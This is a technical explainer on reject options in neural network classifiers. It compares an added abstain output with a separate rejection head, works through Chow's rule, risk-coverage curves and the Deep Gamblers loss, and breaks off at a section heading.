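# Reject classes in classifiers: an added abstain output or a separate rejection head, and what each does to accuracy

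## What it means for a classifier to abstain, and how abstention is scored

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or one of the ten digits for a scanned mark. An ordinary classifier always gives an answer, even when the picture is a blur or shows something not on the list. A classifier with a reject option may abstain, leaving the input to a person or another system. The idea dates from work on character-reading machines in the 1950s. Research on it now goes by several names (selective classification, learning to defer, outlier detection, open-set recognition), and scoring methods are not the same across all these fields. With neural networks, the most common method is to leave the trained network unchanged and withhold any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. Designers can instead build the option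 into the network, either as an extra output alongside the classes (an abstain output) or as a separate part that decides whether to answer (a rejection head).

### From an input to class probabilities

A neural network classifier first passes the input through a stack of layers that turn it into a list of numbers, called features. A final layer then computes each class's raw score, or logit, as a weighted sum of those features. The network in *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of when an image classifier should withhold its answer, turns each image into 512 features and computes ten logits from them. Because all the logits use the same features, training that changes the earlier layers to improve one output also changes the features used for the others.

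A function called softmax converts the K logits z₁ … z_K into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier picks the class with the largest probability. During training, each example comes with its correct class y, and the usual penalty, cross-entropy, is −log p_y. The penalty here is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training adjusts the last layer and the shared layers together to reduce the average penalty.

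The K probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input is. Nothing in the formula leaves room for "none of these".

### Two reasons to decline

Ambiguity rejection applies to an input that may deserve rejection because it lies between known classes, like a handwritten mark that could be a 4 or a 9. More training data often does not help, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021). The classes may really overlap, so that the same mark is sometimes a 4 and sometimes a 9. The survey also counts as ambiguity cases where the model is too simple for the task, such as one that can only draw a straight boundary where the true boundary curves.

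Novelty rejection is for inputs that belong to none of the trained classes or, more loosely, resemble nothing in the training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, give the example of a medical system that withholds its prediction for patients younger than those in its training set. The model may place such a patient far from its decision boundary, in a region where it had no training data.

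An ordinary classifier estimates how probable each class is given the input, but not how common such an input is. Hendrickx and colleagues conclude that these models support ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection. They are right about what the models represent, but in practice class probabilities carry some information about novelty, and the measurements below show how much.

### Chow's rule

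When should a classifier decline an ambiguous input? Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs c. Write ηₖ(x) for the true probability that input x belongs to class k. Answering "k" is wrong with probability 1 − ηₖ(x), so that is its expected cost. The cheapest answer is the most probable class, at an expected cost of 1 − maxₖ ηₖ(x). Rejecting costs c regardless. Rejection is therefore the cheaper choice when 1 − maxₖ ηₖ(x) > c, which is to say when

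maxₖ ηₖ(x) < 1 − c.

At exact equality, the two choices have the same loss. The decision on one input doesn't affect the loss on any other, so making the choice with the lower loss for each input also gives the lowest average loss.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case with two classes and c = 0.2, in which the classifier answers only if one class has a probability above 0.8. The decision is the same whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. If c is above one half, a two-class system never rejects, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least one half.

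The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who developed it for character recognition in 1957 and published an analysis of the trade-off it produces in January 1970. Agrawala (1977) reprinted the analysis in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. One of Chow's examples has two equally common classes whose measurements follow bell curves of equal width. The best policy is to reject every input within a certain distance of the midpoint between the two averages. If the averages are two standard deviations apart and c = 0.2, that distance is about 0.7 standard deviations by Chow's formulas. The system then rejects 33% of inputs, and wrong answers fall from 15.9% of all inputs to 4.5%.

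Chow also showed that as a classifier rejects more inputs, each further rejection removes fewer errors. An input at the threshold is wrong with probability c, so removing one more error takes about five more rejections when c is 0.2 and about twenty when c is 0.05.

Chow's rule assumes that the true class probabilities are known, but a network only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

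### The selective classifier and its curve

The rule also needs a price for rejection, and often nobody can name one. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask the reader to imagine setting the cost of an autopilot that disengages against the cost of one that errs. They work instead with a pair of functions (f, g). The classifier f gives a label. The selection function g gives 1 for "answer" and 0 for "decline". Two quantities describe the pair:

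coverage = the average of g(x) over all inputs

selective error = (the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly) / coverage

Coverage is the share of inputs answered, and selective error is the error rate on those inputs. A designer can fix a target selective error and seek the highest coverage, or fix a target coverage and seek the lowest selective error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that both problems have solutions of the same form as Chow's cost-based problem. In each case, the system picks the best label, rejects the input if the expected loss exceeds a threshold, and if necessary decides at random for inputs exactly at the threshold. Only the value of the threshold differs between the three problems.

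In practice g needs a confidence score, and the simplest is the largest softmax probability, maxₖ pₖ. Geifman and El-Yaniv called it softmax response and noted that it had been folklore among neural network researchers for years. The system answers if the score reaches a threshold τ and declines otherwise. The score only has to rank right answers above wrong ones, so it need not be an accurate probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared softmax response with a slower method that runs the network many times with random units switched off and measures how much the output varies. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, softmax response had an error of 10% at 60% coverage, compared with more than 20% for the slower method. Softmax response is still the standard baseline, for example in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026).

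A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate at every confidence threshold. It plots the error rate among the test inputs the classifier is most confident about against coverage, the share of inputs kept, which runs from a single input to all of them. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) reports error rates at several coverages for softmax response on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The error was 6.79% at full coverage, 2.89% at 90%, 1.05% at 80% and 0.42% at 70%.

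Many papers summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. These areas are not always comparable. The Pap smear study divides the area by the width of the range it sweeps, which starts at one test input rather than at zero, and notes that this gives slightly larger values than the undivided area. The far left of the curve is also unstable, since a single mistake among a handful of answers changes the error substantially. With no answers at all, the selective error is undefined, and *ShiftGuard* leaves it undefined rather than recording a zero, which would look like a perfect score.

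### Setting the threshold

To reach a target coverage, a designer runs the trained network on held-out inputs, which don't need labels, and sets the threshold τ from the confidence scores. For 90% coverage, τ is the 10th percentile of those scores. With 1,000 inputs, the 100 lowest scores fall below τ.

The threshold needs to be set on inputs the network was not trained on. A network tends to score its training examples higher than new ones, so a threshold taken from the training set is too strict and rejects too many new inputs. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a softmax-response threshold on the training images for a coverage of 75% and got 64.16% on the test images. Across six targets, coverage differed from the target by an average of about 12 percentage points. With n held-out inputs, their bound places the true coverage within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the target with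 a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 inputs and 95% certainty, that is just under two percentage points. The guarantee no longer holds if the inputs in use differ in kind from the held-out ones.

A target error rate is harder to meet, because measuring errors requires labels and a low error rate on a small sample may be luck. The 2017 method of Geifman and El-Yaniv uses binary search to find a threshold. At each step it counts the errors among the accepted held-out inputs and computes the highest true error rate compatible with that count. If this upper bound is below the target, it tries a looser threshold; otherwise it tries a stricter one. The method divides the permitted chance of failure among the steps. For a network with 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a target of 1% error and a failure chance of one in a thousand, the system answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those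 wrong.

### Scoring the detection of outliers

The same score can also be tested for outlier detection, which means measuring how well it separates inputs that belong to the trained classes from inputs that belong to none of them. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set the pattern for this test. Known-class inputs are the positives and outliers are the negatives. At any threshold, the true positive rate is the share of known-class inputs that the system accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of outliers that it accepts. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

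The area under that curve, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen outlier. A useless score gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. The false positive rate at 95% true positives measures only one point on the curve. It is the share of outliers that pass when the threshold lets 95% of known inputs pass, so lower is better.

Hendrycks and Gimpel used softmax response as their score, and their results show both why it lasted as a baseline and why people distrust it. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, which is absurd if read as a probability. Yet the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90%, because most real digits scored even higher. The AUROC was 95% for a CIFAR-10 network tested against photographs of scenes, but 61% for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text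 and tested on weblogs, which are much closer to its training data. A 2021 review, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, still described the baseline as "nontrivial to surpass".

Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones among known inputs, and a score can be good at one task and poor at the other. Neither measure accounts for how common outliers are. If 1,000 known inputs arrive along with 10 outliers, a threshold set at 95% true positives rejects 50 known inputs to catch at most 10 outliers.

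### Three meanings of accuracy

Whether those 50 known inputs count toward accuracy depends on how accuracy is defined. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs from the classes it was trained on. If it had to answer all of them, it would label 900 correctly. With its reject option, it declines 100, 60 of which it would have labeled incorrectly.

| | Label right | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
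| Answered | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Rejected | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Known-class accuracy is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, when the classifier answers every input. Accuracy on answered inputs is 860 out of 900, or 95.6%, for a selective error of 4.4%. Net accuracy, the share of all known-class inputs that the classifier answers correctly, is 860 out of 1,000, or 86%. Depending on the measure, an author could truthfully report that the reject option raised accuracy by more than five points, lowered it by four, or left it unchanged.

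Net accuracy equals accuracy on answered inputs times coverage, here 0.956 × 0.9. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, use this product to build their own measures, and *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) uses it to check its results. In the CIFAR-10 figures above, reducing coverage from 100% to 80% cuts selective error from 6.79% to 1.05% but lowers net accuracy from 93.2% to 79.2%.

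The best measure depends on what happens to the rejected inputs. If a competent person handles them, accuracy on answered inputs is close to what the user cares about. If a rejection leaves the user without an answer, net accuracy is the better guide, although it ignores the 60 mistakes the system avoided. Condessa and colleagues proposed a measure that includes them, the share of inputs either answered correctly or rejected when the label would have been wrong, which is 92% here. If someone can supply c, Chow's costs are enough to decide whether to reject. The total cost is 100 without rejection (100 errors) and 40 + 100c with it (40 errors and 100 rejections), so rejecting is worthwhile if c is below 0.6.

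A system can lower its selective error by answering less, so comparing two systems by selective error means little unless both run at the same coverage. Condessa and colleagues note that when two reject mechanisms on the same classifier reject the same number of inputs, the one that keeps more correct answers is better for any rejection penalty up to the penalty for an error.

Putting a threshold on a finished classifier cannot change its known-class accuracy, since every label stays the same, and can only lower its net accuracy or leave it unchanged. But when an abstain output or rejection head is trained with the classifier, its training signal can reach the shared layers and change the labels, for better or worse, as well as which inputs are rejected. Interpreting a gain or loss reported for either design therefore requires knowing which of the three accuracies changed, and whether it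 changed because the network labels inputs differently or because it rejects different ones.

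## How the two designs differ in formulas and gradients

A softmax with an abstain output is equivalent to an ordinary K-way softmax plus a yes-or-no probability of rejection, so both designs can be written in the same form. They differ in how they compute the rejection score. An abstain output shares a softmax with the classes, so its rejection score depends on the class logits, while a separate head's score does not. This dependence changes the effect of each training example, the kinds of input the classifier can reject, and how readily it rejects them.

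### Splitting the softmax in two

Write z₁ … z_K for the class logits and z_r for the logit of the abstain output. Softmax over all K+1 outputs gives the probability of rejection:

p_r = exp(z_r) / (exp(z_r) + Σₖ exp(zₖ))

Let L = log Σₖ exp(zₖ), a quantity called the log-sum-exp of the class logits. It works as a soft maximum: it is never below the largest class logit and never more than log K above it. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(z_r) gives

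p_r = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), where u = z_r − L.

The right-hand side is the sigmoid function, σ(u), which turns any number into a probability. *Know Your Limits* (2020), a paper on uncertainty estimates, describes how softmax with two outputs reduces to a sigmoid of their difference. Here z_r and L act as the two outputs, so the abstain output in effect competes against all the classes combined.

The class probabilities split just as neatly:

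pₖ = (1 − p_r) × qₖ

Here the qₖ are the ordinary K-way softmax probabilities, computed from the class logits alone. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, likewise write the probability of a class as the probability that the input is a known one times the probability of that class given that it is known. Dividing each pₖ by 1 − p_r recovers the ordinary class probabilities from the larger softmax.

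If the class logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the reject logit is 1.5, the exponentials of the class logits add up to 11.11. The log of that sum, L, is 2.41, and the reject logit minus L, u, is −0.91. The sigmoid of u gives a reject probability of 0.2875. A four-way softmax gives the same reject probability, along with class probabilities of 0.474, 0.174 and 0.064. Dividing these by 0.7125, the probability of not rejecting, gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the same probabilities the three class logits give without an abstain output.

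Work on outlier detection uses the same identity. *ViM* (2022) appends an extra logit to a trained classifier, uses that logit's softmax probability as an outlier score, and shows that this score ranks inputs exactly as the extra logit minus L does. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) uses −L alone, which it calls the free energy. An ordinary classifier therefore already provides one of the two terms in u.

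### One loss or two

Because cross-entropy takes a logarithm, a product of probabilities becomes a sum of losses. For an example from known class y, the loss is

−log p_y = −log q_y − log(1 − p_r).

The first term is the ordinary K-way loss, and the second is the loss of a binary classifier whose correct output is "answer". For an example whose target is "reject", the loss is only −log p_r, which is the same binary classifier's loss when the correct output is "reject". In the numerical example, if the first class is correct, the K-way loss of 0.41 and the binary loss of 0.34 add up to the four-way loss of 0.75.

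*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) trains a classifier alongside a network that generates fake images, and uses output K+1 for "generated". It explicitly splits the classifier's loss into a supervised part, which depends only on the K classes, and a part for distinguishing real images from generated ones.

A separate head can use the same two losses, with its own score s in place of u. Bitterwolf and colleagues built such a network with K+1 outputs, putting the first K through a softmax and the last through a sigmoid. Its final layer, like that of a classifier with an abstain output, computes K+1 weighted sums of the same features. The two designs differ only in whether L is subtracted from the last sum before the sigmoid. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) calls the joint version a coupled loss and the separate one a decoupled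 loss, and identifies the class logits in the coupled loss's rejection penalty as the key difference.

Either design could reproduce the other if its rejection part were flexible enough. If z_r could be any function of the input, the network could learn z_r = s + L and match any rejection head exactly. A single linear layer on top of the features can't do this, because it computes only a weighted sum of the features, and L is a nonlinear function of them.

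Splitting the loss into two terms lets either design learn from known-class inputs that have no class labels. The −log q_y term can't be computed for these inputs, but the −log(1 − p_r) term can, and *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* uses it to train a (K+1)-way softmax on unlabelled images. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that a separate head can learn from such inputs, and they say that a background class offers no direct way to do this, but the two-part loss provides one.

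The joint softmax has one more output than it needs. Subtracting z_r from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a designer can fix the reject logit at zero. Then u = −L, and the probability of answering is Z/(Z+1), where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the class logits. *Semi-supervised Learning using Adversarial Training with Good and Bad Samples* (2019) implements its K+1 classes this way, with only K output units.

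*ZeroPoint* (2026), which describes a text model that picks one option from a list or none of them, tested whether learning the reject logit works better than fixing it at zero. The test trained only the output layers, on two text encoders. On each encoder, the fixed and learned logits gave the same rate of correct decisions. The fixed logit separated answerable from unanswerable inputs slightly better, by 0.002 and 0.003 in AUROC, but the learned logit gave better calibrated probabilities. Leaving out the training examples with no correct option had a much larger effect. On one encoder, a softmax trained without them had a rate of correct decisions 8.6 percentage points lower than the model with the fixed logit.

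### What each example does to the logits

The gradient of a loss with respect to a logit is the rate at which the loss changes as the logit increases. Training moves the logit in the direction opposite to the gradient. For softmax with cross-entropy, the gradient for each output's logit is the output's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct output and 0 for the rest.

The table uses the same logits as before, and the separate head has the same reject probability, 0.2875. A positive number means that training lowers the score, and a negative number means that training raises it.

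| Example | Design | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Reject score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, class 3 correct | Abstain output | 0.474 | 0.174 | −0.936 | 0.287 |
| Known, class 3 correct | Separate head | 0.665 | 0.245 | −0.910 | 0.287 |
| Outlier | Abstain output | 0.474 | 0.174 | 0.064 | −0.713 |
| Outlier | Separate head | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.713 |

With an abstain output, training on an outlier lowers each class logit in proportion to that class's probability. The largest logit falls the most, so the class probabilities for that input also become more even. With a separate head, the outlier has no direct effect on the class logits.

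In the known example, the classifier wrongly favours class 1. The gradient pushing that class's logit down would be q₁ = 0.665 in an ordinary softmax, but it is only (1 − p_r)q₁ = 0.474 in the joint softmax, or 29% less. If the reject probability were 0.9, the gradient would be a tenth of its normal size. This happens because the binary loss makes rejection less likely by raising L, and L rises fastest when the class logits that are already high increase, even if those classes are wrong.

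Plain cross-entropy limits the damage, because the correct class also gets a stronger push upwards (0.936 instead of 0.910). The label depends on the gap between the wrong class w and the correct class y. An ordinary softmax closes this gap at a rate of 1 + q_w − q_y, and the joint softmax at a rate of 1 + (1 − p_r)(q_w − q_y). In the table those rates are 1.58 and 1.41, so the joint softmax is about 10% slower. While the wrong class leads, the joint rate is always more than half of the ordinary one, however high the reject probability. Losses that reduce the penalty for a mistake when the network abstains can reduce learning further. *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems* (2021) notes that its network still learns from the samples it abstains on, but less.

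A class logit is a weighted sum of features, so the gradient at that logit changes the class's weights in proportion to the features of the current input. With an abstain output, each outlier therefore changes the weights of every class, especially those of the class it resembles. Outliers do not change the class weights when the rejection head is separate. Bitterwolf and colleagues stress that the two losses in their design act on independent outputs and interact only through the shared layers below.

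A separate rejection head can still affect the classifier substantially through the layers they share. A designer who wants to prevent this has to block the head's gradient before it reaches those layers, or train the head after the classifier is finished. An abstain output has no equivalent option under joint cross-entropy, because blocking its effect on the class logits as well as on the shared layers would turn it into a kind of separate head.

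### An abstain output that never gets a target

Suppose we add output K+1 to a classifier and train it on the usual labelled data, changing nothing else. The new output's target is 0 on every example, so the gradient at its logit is the reject probability p_r. Because p_r is always positive, every example pushes the reject logit down. The gradient shrinks with p_r, so p_r approaches zero but never reaches it. If the class logits stayed fixed, p_r would fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training steps.

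A separate head has the same problem if every training example has the target "answer", because its binary loss is then smallest when it always answers. In either case, training does not control the rejection score on inputs unlike the training data, so any rejections of those inputs are accidental.

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024), a philosophical study of the subject, concludes that if no training image is labeled "abstain", ordinary supervised learning can't connect any image with that output, so the loss function has to change. *Deep Gamblers* (2019) changes it by giving the correct class partial credit for probability placed on the abstain output. *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention* (Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) instead scales down the classification loss as the abstain probability rises and adds a penalty for abstaining. If that penalty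 is very large, the abstain probability goes to zero again and the loss reduces to the ordinary one.

### Which regions each design can reject

The last layer receives each input as a point in feature space. With an abstain output, the classifier rejects an input when z_r is at least as large as every zₖ. Each condition z_r ≥ zₖ holds on one side of a flat boundary, so it defines a half-space. The reject region is the intersection of these K half-spaces and is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Using a threshold on p_r instead rounds off the corners but keeps the region convex, because L − z_r is a convex function of the features and the classifier rejects where this function is low.

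A single linear head rejects where one weighted sum exceeds a threshold. That is one half-space.

For example, suppose there is one feature, h, with class A clustered around −2 and class B around 2. Let their logits be −3h and 3h, and let the reject logit be a constant 3. The abstain output has the largest logit when h is between −1 and 1, which is where an ambiguous input would fall. A linear rejection head can only reject everything above some point or everything below it, so it can't reject an input at 0 without also rejecting one of the two classes.

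Now suppose the inputs to reject are novel ones at −6 and 6. A convex region that contains both points also contains everything between them, including both classes, so the abstain output fails here too. A head with a hidden layer of just two units succeeds because it can compute max(0, h − 4) + max(0, −h − 4) − 0.5, which is positive only when h is below −4.5 or above 4.5.

The limit comes from computing the reject logit as a weighted sum, not from the softmax. An abstain output with its own hidden layer could also reject both ends. The extra logit in *ViM* is not a weighted sum either. It measures how far a feature vector lies from the subspace that holds most of the training data's variation, and this distance grows in every direction away from that subspace.

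Softmax response can reject regions that an abstain output with a linear logit on the same features can't. With three classes arranged in a triangle and a threshold above one half, softmax response rejects a central area with three arms, one along the boundary between each pair of classes. This area isn't convex, and the linear abstain output can only reject a convex region, so it would have to miss parts of the arms or cover some of the space between them.

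In practice these limits are looser than they sound, because they apply to the last-layer features, and training can change the earlier layers so that very different rejected inputs end up close together. Real networks also have hundreds of features, which leaves much more room than a line does. But the shared layers then have to learn to move these inputs together. *Background Splitting* (2020), on finding rare categories among mostly irrelevant images, notes that a linear softmax encourages all background images to have similar features, which may be a problem when the background is large and diverse. It therefore fixes the background logit at a constant, so the network doesn't have to learn weights for such a mixed class. This doesn't change the possible shapes of the decision regions, since any linear reject logit can be subtracted from the others.

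With several reject outputs, the classifier could reject a union of convex regions, one for each output. *BackSplit* (2025), a study of lesion segmentation in medical images, gives a related reason to divide up the background. It factorises the softmax around a single class and proves that merging all the other classes under one background label can reduce the information about the network's parameters but cannot increase it. Using several reject outputs does, however, require someone to sort the rejected examples into groups.

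### The largest output or a threshold

*Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual decision rules. A classifier with an extra class rejects an input when that class scores highest, while a separate rejection function compares its score with a threshold, commonly 0.5 for a sigmoid head.

The two rules can disagree even when the probability of rejection is the same. With three class logits of 1 and a reject logit of 1.2, each class has a probability of 0.24 and the abstain output has 0.29, so the classifier rejects because the abstain output is the largest. With a separate rejection head that gave the same reject probability and a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would answer.

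Write m for the largest of the K-way probabilities qₖ, which is softmax response computed without the abstain output. The abstain output is the largest when p_r ≥ (1 − p_r)m, or

p_r ≥ m / (1 + m).

The largest-output rule is therefore a threshold that rises with the classifier's confidence. The threshold is close to 0.5 when confidence is very high, 0.25 when three classes are equally likely, and about 0.01 when 100 classes are equally likely. Under this rule, an abstain output trained only on outliers will also reject some ambiguous inputs, because ambiguity lowers m and therefore the threshold.

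At equal reject probabilities, the largest-output rule rejects everything that a 0.5 threshold does and usually more, so its net accuracy is never higher. The loss depends on how many of the additional rejections would have been labeled correctly. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 known-class inputs look like the example above and the class probabilities are accurate. The classifier would label about 33 of them correctly if it answered. Rejecting all 100 lowers net accuracy by about 3.3 percentage points but avoids about 67 mistakes, so selective error probably falls. Known-class accuracy stays the same.

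Neither rule is right for every abstain output, because the meaning of p_r depends on the training loss. If the output learned from outliers, p_r estimates the probability that the input is one, and a threshold of 0.5 picks the more likely alternative. In learning to defer, where a rejected input goes to a human expert, that threshold would be a mistake. The standard loss there, still in use in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), is −log p_y, plus −log p_r whenever the expert's answer is correct. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, explain what this loss makes the outputs estimate. If the expert is right with probability a and class k is correct with probability ηₖ, then at the optimum

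p_r = a / (1 + a) and pₖ = ηₖ / (1 + a).

If the expert is right 80% of the time and the best class has a probability of 60%, p_r is 0.44 and the output for the best class is 0.33. The system should defer, and the largest-output rule does so. A threshold of 0.5 on p_r would keep the input. Because a can't exceed 1, p_r never exceeds 0.5 at this optimum, so a correctly trained system with that threshold would never defer to a fallible expert.

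Trained networks do sometimes go above 0.5, which implies an expert who is right more than 100% of the time. Cao and colleagues avoid this with a design halfway between an abstain output and a separate head. The classes have an ordinary K-way softmax, and a binary loss trains the estimate of the expert's accuracy. The estimate still uses the class logits, but leaves the largest one out of its denominator:

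exp(z_r) / (exp(z_r) + Σₖ exp(zₖ) − maxₖ exp(zₖ))

This stays between 0 and 1, and it exceeds the top class probability exactly when z_r is the largest logit. Cao and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a simulated expert who was 94% accurate on 60 of the classes and guessed on the rest. The joint softmax classified 40% of the images and deferred the rest to the expert, while the new design classified 85%. The combined error of classifier and expert was almost the same, at 18.7% with the joint softmax and 19.3% with the new design, so the joint softmax's extra deferrals had brought little benefit.

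A separate head's score can't be meaningfully compared with the largest class logit, because adding 10 to every class logit leaves the K-way loss unchanged but would make rejection based on that comparison much rarer. In the joint softmax, the same shift changes p_r, so the training loss fixes the level of the class logits relative to z_r. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* objects that Bitterwolf and colleagues reject on the head's score alone. The objection is fair if the system should also decline ambiguous inputs, since a head trained only to spot outliers isn't trained to detect ambiguity. The paper's own decoupled method converts both outputs into probability estimates, then combines them with weights that depend on how serious each kind of mistake is.

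A designer can also adjust how often either system rejects, for instance by requiring z_r to exceed the largest class logit by some margin t. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* tunes such a margin so that its abstain-output baselines reach a chosen abstention rate. Without such tuning, a comparison between an abstain output at its default rule and a rejection head with a threshold of 0.5 partly measures the choice of threshold.

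## Training an abstain output without any examples to reject

Without examples labelled "reject", ordinary cross-entropy drives the abstain output towards zero. Ordinary training sets have no such examples, and even their ambiguous inputs carry class labels. For example, a 4 that looks like a 9 is still labelled 4. The loss must therefore let the network reduce its penalty on a hard example by abstaining instead of predicting the correct class. Three methods from 2019 and 2020 do this, and in all of them the network learns to abstain on examples it has difficulty classifying.

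### A bet with money held back

*Deep Gamblers* borrows its loss from betting on horses. Each class is a horse, each training example is a race, and the correct label is the winner. A gambler divides one unit of money among the K horses and may keep some of it in reserve. These K+1 amounts add up to 1, just as softmax probabilities do, so the network's outputs can serve as the bets: pₖ is the stake on class k, and p_r, the probability of the abstain output, is the reserve. A winning bet pays o times the stake, a losing bet pays nothing, and the reserve keeps its value. If horse y wins, the gambler ends the race with

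o × p_y + p_r.

The gambler takes this money into the next race, so results multiply over time. The strategy with the fastest long-run growth is the one with the highest average logarithm of that amount, a principle known as the Kelly criterion. Removing the constant log o and changing the sign turns it into a loss to minimize:

−log(p_y + p_r/o)

Probability on the abstain output counts 1/o as much as probability on the correct class. If o = 1.5 and the gambler bets 0.4 on the first horse and keeps 0.6, the gambler ends up with 1.2 if that horse wins and 0.6 if it loses. Betting everything on that horse would leave the gambler with 1.5 if it wins and nothing if it loses.

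The payoff o must be between 1 and K. If o is below 1, even a winning bet returns less than its stake, so the best strategy is never to bet. If o is above K, the gambler can profit whichever horse wins by spreading the reserve evenly over all of them, and so has no reason to keep any money back.

### The ideal reserve

Suppose there are two classes, the likelier one has a true probability of p, and o is below 2. Equal bets on both horses always return less than their total cost, so the gambler should back only the favourite. With a stake of b, the gambler ends up with 1 + (o − 1)b after a win and 1 − b after a loss. The expected logarithm is

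p log(1 + (o − 1)b) + (1 − p) log(1 − b).

Setting its derivative to zero gives a stake of (po − 1)/(o − 1) and a reserve of

p_r = o(1 − p)/(o − 1).

If po is 1 or less, the best stake is zero and the gambler keeps everything. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020), a follow-up to *Deep Gamblers*, proves the same formula. For o = 1.5 it gives these bets:

| True probabilities | Bet on the likelier class | Reserve |
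|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

The gambler bets nothing once p falls to 1/o, which is two thirds here. Chow's rule has the same cut-off when the penalty for a rejection is 1 − 1/o times the penalty for an error, or one third of it here. Choosing the payoff o is therefore equivalent to choosing the penalty for rejection.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), which still uses the method, calls the extra class a "calibrated abstention mechanism". But the reserve isn't calibrated as a probability of error, since in the table it is three times that probability until the reserve reaches 1.

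In this formula, the ideal reserve depends only on the true class probabilities, so the abstain output would add no information for anyone who knew them. With two classes, the ideal reserve ranks inputs exactly as softmax response would, except that every input below the cut-off gets the same score of 1.

With more classes, the reserve can even be a worse guide to errors than the top probability. For example, with three classes and a payoff of 2.5, if an input has probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the gambler does best by betting on the two most likely classes and keeps only 0.25 in reserve. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the gambler bets only on the most likely class and keeps 0.67. The abstain output would reject the second input before the first, although the classifier is wrong about the second 40% of the time and about the first 50% of the time.

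So any benefit has to come from how the loss shapes the network during training. *Deep Gamblers* makes nearly the same point, that the ideal score can be derived from the class probabilities without training a network, and that the core of the method is a better hidden representation. When the researchers applied softmax response to their trained digit classifier, it rejected almost the same images as the abstain output. Their evidence for the better representation is weaker, consisting mainly of two-dimensional plots in which the digit classes look more cleanly separated than in an ordinary network.

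### What the gambler's loss did to accuracy

*Deep Gamblers* reports results on CIFAR-10, SVHN house-number digits, and photographs of cats and dogs. The table gives the percentage of errors each system made on the images it answered.

| Images | Coverage | Softmax response | Gambler's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 6.79 | 6.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| SVHN | 100% | 3.21 | 3.24 |
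| SVHN | 80% | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Cats vs. Dogs | 100% | 3.58 | 2.93 |
| Cats vs. Dogs | 80% | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The gains at full coverage are gains in known-class accuracy, so part of the improvement at 80% coverage on CIFAR-10 and Cats vs. Dogs must come from the better classifier. On SVHN, rejection improved while accuracy stayed about the same. The softmax-response figures come from an earlier paper by Geifman and El-Yaniv, and the gambler's error bars measure variation between neighbouring payoffs rather than between repeated runs.

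The cats and dogs result is odd given the theory. The best single model used a payoff of 2, equal to the number of classes. At that payoff, a gambler does equally well with any reserve from zero to twice the probability of the less likely class, so the loss has no single ideal reserve. Yet the network trained with this loss was more accurate than the ordinary one.

The same paper tests novelty rejection in a small experiment. A network was trained on two overlapping clusters centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), then tested with a third cluster at (5, −5). The abstain output rejected the new cluster about as readily as points near the class boundary. A score based on the spread of the class probabilities rejected it only after rejecting most of the other points. However, the loss has no term for inputs from outside the trained classes, and (5, −5) lies on the line where the two classes are equally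 likely, so a score that detects only ambiguity between them could also have rejected the new cluster.

### Why the network may abstain on everything

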